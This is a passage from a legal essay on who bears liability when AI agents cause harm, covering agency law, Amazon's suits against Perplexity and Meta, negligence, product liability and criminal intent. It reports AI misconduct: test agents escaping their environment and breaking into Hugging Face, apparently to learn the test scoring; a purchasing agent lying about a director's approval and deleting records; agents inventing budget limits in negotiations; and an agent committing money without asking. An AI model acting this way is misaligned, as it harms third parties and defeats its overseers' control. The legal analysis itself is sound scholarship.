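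Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses agency law to identify the problems, but is less confident about solving them. Principals usually control human agents by rewarding good work, monitoring them and taking action when they misbehave. Kolt argues that these methods might not work for AI agents, which make decisions very quickly, on a large scale and in ways people can't interpret. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for consent or whether it can delegate to other agents. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure that makes AI agents' activities visible and establishes who is liable for them.

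The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* goes further, arguing that an AI system would be unfit to be a legal agent even if it were a legal person. Under the *Restatement*, a legal agent serves a single principal unless everyone involved agrees otherwise. But an AI agent follows rules from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that built the product and the user. The developer's instructions generally override the user's for safety and security. An AI agent loyal only to its user would carry out illegal orders. The paper concludes that only the provider could plausibly be the legal agent, and that the provider would have to take full responsibility for what the software does. It also notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions.

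Law professor Christina Lee calls the developers of AI agents "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Developers have a lasting influence over what an agent does for its user, but they fit none of agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for holding them to that law's duties. Lee proposes adapting those duties to cover developers.

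None of these scholars thinks current software can be held to a legal duty the way a clerk can. They disagree about how much engineering can achieve without such a duty. Desai and Riedl's approach would have worked well for the trade accounts, because the vendors' systems could have required a director to log in. It would not have prevented the mistake with the bolts, because an API would process an order for the wrong thread just like an order for the right one.

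API controls also work only on AI agents that use the API. OpenAI's Operator, which Kolt describes, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser, much as a person would. An AI agent logged in as a customer can do whatever the customer could do, unless the website can tell them apart. A shop that wants to restrict such agents has to recognise them, but their developers may prefer them to go unrecognised.

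### Who is shopping on Amazon?

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that Amazon won a temporary order against Comet in March 2026. The order was on hold during Perplexity's appeal, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August.

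The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court held that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user had accessed Amazon's computers.

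Calling the assistant a tool only partly decided the case. It ruled out the assistant itself, but the court still had to decide whether the tool was being used by the user or by Perplexity, whose servers worked out where to click. The court chose the user because of the route the data took. Ropes & Gray warns that the result could be different for an AI agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers.

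The judges kept the ruling narrow. They said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with the article, sees a risk of inconsistent decisions. At some point a provider will do so much for its users that a court treats the provider as the one acting, and nobody knows where that point is. Goldman also asks whether users, if they are the ones accessing Amazon, may also be the ones breaking its rules. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

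On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' log-in details. Meta says that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

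A customer who asks Muse to buy a kettle could therefore owe Amazon the price and also be in breach of its terms. This follows from treating Muse as a tool, but it puts the breach on the person who probably knows least about how Muse works. Amazon has so far taken action against the developers. To win in contract, it would have to show that a developer had itself agreed to the terms. Otherwise it would need another claim, such as inducing customers to break them. Contract claims can succeed. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn failed to use the hacking statute to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and an order against hiQ.

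### A right to send an AI agent

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it in July as Senate bill 5051. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require the large platforms it covers to admit authorised AI agents from other companies. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

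Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, thinks independent AI agents could counter the power of online platforms by helping users find better deals and avoid manipulative page designs. Amazon answers, in a statement that Constantin quotes, that companies making purchases for customers should respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. That comparison supports Amazon if Muse is a business dealing with another business. It is weaker if Muse is only the customer's tool, like a shopping list, because restaurants don't usually ban such tools.

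The bill would also restore some of the protections users lose when software replaces a legal agent. According to The Regulatory Review, AI agents would need documented authorisation that was limited in scope and that the user could withdraw, and they would have to keep records of their actions. These limits would protect users most if sellers could see them. A seller who knew that a customer had authorised purchases of up to $500 could hardly insist on payment for a $900 order.

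The June draft would also give AI agents a duty of loyalty to their users, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Software cannot pay damages, so this duty would do little for users unless the provider were liable for a breach. In Riedl and Desai's example, the provider would then owe the user the $25 difference between the two prices. Few people would sue over $25, even if they discovered the cheaper offer, so enforcement would probably depend on a regulator or on class actions, which many providers' terms do not allow.

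## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

A stranger harmed by an AI agent usually has no contract to enforce and has to rely on tort law, which compensates people for wrongs other than broken contracts. The main claims are negligence and product liability, and in both the agent's autonomy affects what the victim can prove and against whom.

### Proving carelessness

Suppose the terms of the supplier's portal don't help it, so it sues the manufacturer in negligence for the £400,000 it spent rebuilding its customer records. Whether or not AI is involved, English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and they have not settled whether wiping data counts as damage to property. If the supplier overcomes this obstacle, it has to show that a reasonable company would have acted differently, for instance by not letting the agent delete records.

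American courts sometimes judge carelessness by the Learned Hand test, named after the judge who proposed it and discussed in Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If blocking deletions would have cost the manufacturer £1,000, and there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing records worth £400,000, the expected loss was only £400, so it was reasonable to take the risk. At one in a hundred, the expected loss was £4,000, and the manufacturer was careless. But the probability may be unknown for an agent released last month, and the manufacturer can honestly say it had no reason to suspect the higher figure.

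Foreseeability is less of an obstacle. As with the Law Commission's household robot, the supplier doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that Post Office workmen had left open, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. Likewise, the supplier would need to show only that it was foreseeable that an agent with deletion rights might delete something it shouldn't.

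Yao (2026) discusses a similar argument in *Acting with AI* about alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people wanted. This kind of failure may be foreseeable even when nobody could have predicted the particular case. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide the blame, since the developer and the user could both have foreseen the general risk.

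The manufacturer might argue that the agent's own decision caused the loss. English courts have rejected a similar argument about people. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped from an island while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. They had chosen to do it, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could still be liable, because the supervisors were there to prevent this. An AI agent's decision should be an even weaker excuse, because the victim cannot sue the agent as the yacht's owner could have sued the boys.

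Proving that better care would have saved the records may be harder. Suppose experts rerun the job ten thousand times with each set of instructions. The agent deletes the records in 100 runs with the manufacturer's original instructions and in 60 with more careful ones. Careful instructions would have prevented only 40 per cent of the deletions, so this one would probably have happened anyway, and the supplier gets nothing under the usual rule. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which multiplies the loss by the probability that carelessness caused it. The supplier would then receive 0.4 × £400,000, or £160,000.

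Some American states accept that rule, but it would be a substantial change in England, where the House of Lords refused to apply it to a delayed cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). The experiment also requires that the developer has kept the same version of the model and that someone has kept a record of the job.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

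*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no case in which the defence had succeeded, so the legislature was acting in advance. The analysis gave one example of an attempt, the Air Canada chatbot case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would use the bill to exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted law addresses this by expressly preserving other defences. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the bill would not make a victim's case easier to prove.

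Courts will have to separate the defence that California's AB 316 forbids from those it permits. The manufacturer could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could use much the same evidence to argue that nobody would have expected a program for buying bolts to delete customer records. It might also call the agent's decision an intervening cause, as in the Law Commission's example. AB 316 permits arguments about causation, but this one depends on the agent's autonomy, which is no defence under the statute. The most sensible reading is probably that a defendant can use unpredictability to show that it took reasonable care, but not to suggest that responsibility passed to the machine. On that reading, AB 316 preserves agents' legal status as tools but doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the harm they cause.

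### Proving a defect

Under American product liability law, a maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every unit, and the victim usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, so much of the dispute is still about whether the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger.

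Herbosch points out that most harmful AI outputs result from training rather than from a faulty sensor or component. Courts therefore tend to treat them as design defects, and victims lose strict liability. He would treat poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, but the comparison is a little strained. A cracked bottle differs from the other bottles on the line, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training. A court would also need a standard for good data before it could call the data poor, and that standard might resemble reasonable care.

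The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs supplied online. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to strict tool status, because an unexpected choice by the agent doesn't excuse the company that built it.

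The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a company fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut either presumption. In most member states, it can also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

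None of this would help the supplier with the deleted records. Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. Companies have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault claims easier. If a victim proved a relevant fault, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

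In Britain, lawyers doubt whether software supplied online is a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. New Jersey legislators are considering a much stricter rule. Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Businesses that develop or distribute chatbots could be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. An Assembly committee approved the bill in October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and it was before a second committee in mid-November.

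A5607 would avoid many disputes about what a developer could have foreseen, but it protects only people who use a chatbot, not third parties harmed by one. An earlier New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine companies $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct but excuse those that had made reasonable efforts. Under A5607, by contrast, a company would pay even for an injury it could not reasonably have prevented, so it would have a reason to keep risky chatbots off the market as well as to make them safer.

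### Developer, deployer or user

Herbosch argues that developers should usually bear the cost of harm, for much the same reasons that producers pay for defective products. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the expense through their prices. But he thinks users should be responsible for risks they understand. He sees no reason to put all the blame on the developer if, for example, a doctor treats a patient solely on the basis of a chatbot's analysis.

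Herbosch also worries about too much liability. The buyer of an early self-driving car pays for convenience, but years of development might make the roads safer for everyone. Developers can't charge buyers for that wider benefit, so heavy liability could delay a valuable technology. Herbosch concludes that society should sometimes bear part of the risk. Unless the state compensates victims, however, the people who happen to get hurt will bear that part themselves.

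Overall, he thinks today's AI agents are similar enough to ordinary products for existing law to cope, with adjustments such as those for causation and training data. The *Dorset Yacht* case supports him, since judges have long dealt with harm that comes about through someone else's decision. But his adjustments are more than minor, because many claims would fail without them. His longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), covers only existing and foreseeable systems, which he describes as good at specific tasks but lacking general intelligence. He accepts that as AI improves, courts may have to pay more attention to the agent's own behaviour.

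Yao's framework separates three situations: a person controls every step the software takes, a person and an AI agent work together towards the person's goal, or the agent starts pursuing something nobody asked for. A court would use a timestamped log of instructions, actions and approvals to classify the step that caused the harm.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a client specifies the result but not the method, and is not usually liable for the contractor's wrongs. On this view, the developer or deployer that let the agent make large financial commitments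 without asking should be responsible. The man would share the blame only if he had knowingly given the agent that power.

For drift, Yao relies on the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee's "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. Yao would likewise not hold the user of a drifting agent liable, but would hold its developer strictly liable for a defective design.

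In the purchasing case, liability would depend on why the agent deleted the records. If the log showed that duplicate entries were blocking an order, the agent was still trying to buy bolts, and the court would look at the permissions the manufacturer had given it. If nothing connected the deletion to an order, the agent had drifted, and the developer would pay. Yao's rule therefore departs from treating the agent strictly as a tool.

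Yao's scheme has a gap where it relies on product liability. As Herbosch points out, liability for a design defect usually depends on whether the maker could reasonably have built something safer. If the developer shows that it could not have, the supplier loses its claim against the developer, and the court has already excused the manufacturer. The rules for human employees don't have this gap, because the victim of an employee's frolic can still sue the employee.

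The scheme also gives companies a reason to argue about what the agent was trying to do. The deployer will say that the agent drifted from its instructions, and the developer will say that it was following them. These companies may also control the evidence. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective, which is a good way to deal with concealment. But even a complete log might not show why an agent acted, since a language model's account of its reasons can be inaccurate.

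Yao's proposal for a "Reasonable Agent" standard is easier to apply because a judge can check whether a product has the required features without understanding how the model works. Developers would have to make their agents ask before taking high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, and periodically check that they are still pursuing the user's goal. Developers would also have to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. The requirement to ask would have given the manager a chance to stop the purchasing agent before it told a vendor that a director had approved an account.

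### Hiring software and self-driving cars

The usual assumption is that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the result. An American employment case and Britain's laws on automated vehicles depart from that assumption in different ways.

Derek Mobley, a black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his potential employer and only supplied the software.

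In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed much of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. American discrimination statutes apply to employers' agents as well as to employers, and she held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent, even if an employer used its product to filter applicants, because a spreadsheet only applies the employer's criteria. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The judge saw no reason to distinguish between software and a person doing this.

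The legal agent here is Workday, and its software remains a thing. But a supplier's liability depends partly on what its software does, so a developer that sells more autonomous products takes on more legal risk. The ruling decided only that Mobley's claims could go ahead, not that anybody had discriminated against him. It also depended on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it offers little help to the supplier with the deleted data.

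British law goes further and can relieve the person in the driving seat of responsibility. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who can include the person in the driving seat. The victims don't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

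Parliament dealt with criminal responsibility in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government aims to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for the way it drives. They will still have to take over when the vehicle prompts them to, and will remain responsible for matters such as insurance. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity will be accountable to regulators for how the vehicle behaves.

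This arrangement still treats the vehicle as a tool, while accepting that it can, in the statute's words, be "driving itself". Responsibility depends on whether an approved system was in control, which data from the vehicle can usually establish. The victim can be paid before anyone finds out why the car swerved. Office software would be harder to regulate this way. A car is either driving itself or not, but the purchasing agent worked within limits set by a manager, using permissions granted by someone else, and no law required anyone to insure it.

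### When one defendant cannot pay

A victim may not be fully compensated even if a court divides responsibility sensibly. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to manage repeat prescriptions. A large developer built the agent, and a small software firm deploys it for clinics. The agent orders the wrong dose for a patient, who loses $900,000 as a result. The court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility ($450,000) to the developer, 40 per cent ($360,000) to the deployer and 10 per cent ($90,000) to the clinic as the user, but the deployer is insolvent and pays nothing.

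Under joint liability, the patient can demand the whole $900,000 from any liable defendant, and the defendants divide the cost among themselves. If the developer and the clinic split the missing $360,000 in proportion to their shares, the developer pays another $300,000 and the clinic another $60,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, the patient receives $540,000 and bears the missing $360,000.

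California uses both rules. Defendants there are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but owe only their own shares of non-economic losses, such as pain. If $300,000 of the patient's loss was non-economic, she would receive all $600,000 of her economic loss but only 60 per cent of the $300,000, for a total of $780,000.

| Rule | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Patient receives |
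|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $750,000 | $150,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint for economic losses only | $650,000 | $130,000 | $780,000 |
| Each pays its own share | $450,000 | $90,000 | $540,000 |

Joint liability is better for victims, and it gives a wealthy developer more reason to check that the firms deploying its agents can pay, because under the other rule a deployer that can't pay costs the developer nothing. But joint liability is harsh on the clinic, which was 10 per cent responsible but pays a sixth of the damages, and could owe the full $900,000 if the developer became insolvent too. The EU directive uses joint liability when several companies are liable for the same damage, and a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. Lawmakers could also require deployers to hold capital or insurance.

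### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that 700 agents were involved. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

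Under Yao's framework, a court might struggle to decide whether this was an unauthorised way of doing the assigned task or a new goal. The answer would not change who was responsible, because OpenAI had built the agents, deployed them and was their only user. The court would therefore not need to choose between developer, deployer and user, but it would still have to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen and done.

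California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, making two main legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public safety or rights. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties.

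Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him comparing AI to cars and toys, which companies must not build or test without proper safeguards if the products can hurt people.

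OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. In August, the company had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning.

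Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a weak legal defence, though it may be a fair complaint about enforcement. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugs without working radios to pick up storm warnings argued that few tugs carried them. Judge Hand, whose formula appears above, held them liable anyway, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Other laboratories that run the same risks may also be careless.

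A ruling would test how specifically a company must be able to foresee a harm. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were unpredictable and often took destructive or deceptive actions to finish their tasks. Defendants usually cite unpredictability in their own defense, but the state presents it as the danger OpenAI should have guarded against. OpenAI could reply that knowing agents sometimes misbehave is different from knowing that they would attack another company. The 80 incidents help the state most if they happened before July and were similar to this one, just as an ox's earlier gorings counted against its owner. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks.

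The court may also have to decide how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021, partly because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's tests fit the traditional idea of a nuisance better than either case does, because the harm came from an activity that spread beyond the company's premises.

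Ordinary product liability would probably not cover the attack, since OpenAI was still testing the models and had not sold them. The strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities fits the case better. It developed from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Renee Henson, a legal scholar whom Herbosch cites, has proposed extending the rule to AI. A court that did so would not need to decide whether OpenAI had been careless, only whether the activity was abnormally dangerous.

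If California wins, the money will go to the state, and Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for compensation. The Unfair Competition Law caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, but the state could ask the court to count every misleading statement or every customer misled. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.

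Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued on 29 September under California's computer crime law. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking. It also wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

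The case may not produce a clear ruling on AB 316, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. The computer crime law also requires that the defendant acted "knowingly and without permission". AB 316 can stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't establish that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing.

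## What happens to laws that depend on intention?

California's computer crime law requires that a defendant acted "knowingly". Theft, fraud, murder and some torts also depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. A tool knows and intends nothing, so when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, a court has to look for the guilty state of mind in a human or company, but sometimes nobody had one.

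### Guilty minds

Lawyers call a guilty state of mind *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines four levels of it. People act purposely if they want a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen. They are reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Serious crimes usually require at least recklessness. Regulatory offences, such as selling contaminated food, often require no *mens rea*, so AI agents cause less difficulty there.

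Deceit is the clearest example among torts. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that the company had the right to use steam power, wrongly assuming that the authorities would consent. The House of Lords held that the directors were not liable, because they had honestly believed what they said. A claimant has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. This is hard to prove, but a claimant who succeeds can recover all the losses the deceit directly caused, even unforeseeable ones, and the defendant cannot reduce the damages by arguing that the victim was careless.

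### Using an agent to commit a crime

If a fraudster tells an AI agent to send fake invoices to a thousand pensioners, treating the agent as a tool works well. The fraudster has the guilty mind, and the agent is only the means, like a printing press.

The result would be the same if a court saw the agent as more like a person. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who gets a child or an unsuspecting adult to carry out a crime is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she did not plan.

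American federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act, and the wording does not require the intermediary to be a person. *Operational Agency* describes an AI system as the "quintessential" innocent agent. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* mentions the doctrine only for less capable systems that people use as instruments. *Michael* suggests that this limit is unnecessary. The nurse's son acted entirely on his own initiative, but the baby's mother was still guilty because she had intended the death.

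People can also be guilty if they deliberately avoid learning the facts. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car containing 110 pounds of marijuana across the border from Mexico. He said he had not known it was there, but there was evidence that he had noticed a secret compartment and deliberately not looked inside. The appeals court upheld his conviction, treating wilful blindness as knowledge. A manager who told an agent to get discounts by any means, and turned off its activity reports to avoid seeing how it got them, might be in the same position.

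### A lie nobody ordered

In the purchasing case, the manager gave the agent a lawful goal, and no human wanted or suspected the false statements about a director's approval. Suppose one vendor relied on them and gave a £6,000 discount that it would otherwise have refused. The contract binds the manufacturer, but only at the discounted price, so the vendor needs another claim to recover the £6,000.

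If a human clerk had knowingly ticked the box, that would probably have been fraud, and the manufacturer would be vicariously liable for the clerk's deceit. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), a firm of solicitors had to compensate a widow after its clerk tricked her into signing over her property, although the firm knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it.

When an AI agent makes a false statement, there is no dishonest employee, and English courts will not find dishonesty by combining what several honest people knew. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent made false statements to the buyer of a bungalow. The owner knew about its history of subsidence, but the estate agent didn't, and the Court of Appeal held that there had been no fraud. American courts can be more flexible with companies. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the court allowed the jury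 to convict a bank of failing to report large cash withdrawals by combining what different employees knew. But combining knowledge would not help the vendor either, because no employee of the manufacturer knew that the AI agent had made the statement.

There is some evidence that agents lie without being told to. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents, one instructed to keep costs down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents had no script, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. Gervais and Nay don't report how often this happened, and they left designing and running the experiments largely to another AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. Human negotiators also bluff about what they can afford, and courts tolerate some of it. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that agents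 will say untrue things to get a better deal, but weaker evidence that they will do what would be fraud in a person.

When no one has an obviously guilty mind, prosecutors may charge the person closest to the system. *Operational Agency* gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for systems they barely control. The driver's job was at least to watch the road, whereas the purchasing manager was busy with other work, which was the reason for having an agent.

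### Judging conduct instead of minds

One solution is to stop asking about intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using software that has none. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards of behaviour, usually reasonable care, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the software, because they see them, not the programs, as the responsible actors. In copyright, for example, the test would be whether an AI company had put enough effort into reducing the risk of infringement. If it had, its practices would count as fair use, and courts would not have to examine each output.

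In the vendor's case, a court would ask whether the manufacturer should have stopped the agent from making declarations on the company's behalf. It probably should have, since few companies would let a new trainee do this unsupervised. English law already has a roughly similar rule. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone misled into a contract can claim damages from the other party unless that party proves it reasonably believed the statement. The manufacturer could not prove this, because nobody there believed anything about a director's approval. The vendor would probably recover its £6,000 without having to show fraud.

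Criminal law has fewer rules like this, but Parliament has added one. Since September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offence does not cover the purchasing case, because a person must have committed the fraud. Parliament could extend the offence to false statements made by a company's software.

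The main drawback of objective standards is that breaching them shows only carelessness, not fraud. Most people think a swindler deserves worse than a firm with poor controls, and the public understands a fraud conviction differently from a fine for bad supervision. Reasonable care may also be too low a standard for compensating victims, because a careful company that replaced its clerks with AI agents would escape the vicarious liability it had for the clerks.

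This result would conflict with one of Ayres and Balkin's own principles. According to *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Ayres and Balkin hold that people generally should not owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. A court that fully applied this principle would sometimes have to make the manufacturer pay even though it had been careful.

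### Attributing the agent's apparent intention

Gervais and Nay would keep asking about intention but look for it in the agent's behaviour. They argue that legal intention has never depended only on what was in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man who had agreed in writing, over drinks, to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Companies have no minds either, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intention. A court could likewise treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the person or company behind the agent.

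They suggest five factors for deciding when to do this. A court would consider how much initiative the system took and whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles. It would also ask whether the system's design encouraged people to rely on it, and whether anyone can explain its behaviour. The last factor is the setting, since finance, healthcare and dealings with children would justify a lower threshold.

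To test persistence, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a small web service while they sabotaged the job with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent often changed its method but never changed its goal. This shows that the agent steadily pursued an assigned task, but it doesn't show whether an agent that says something false has registered that it is false.

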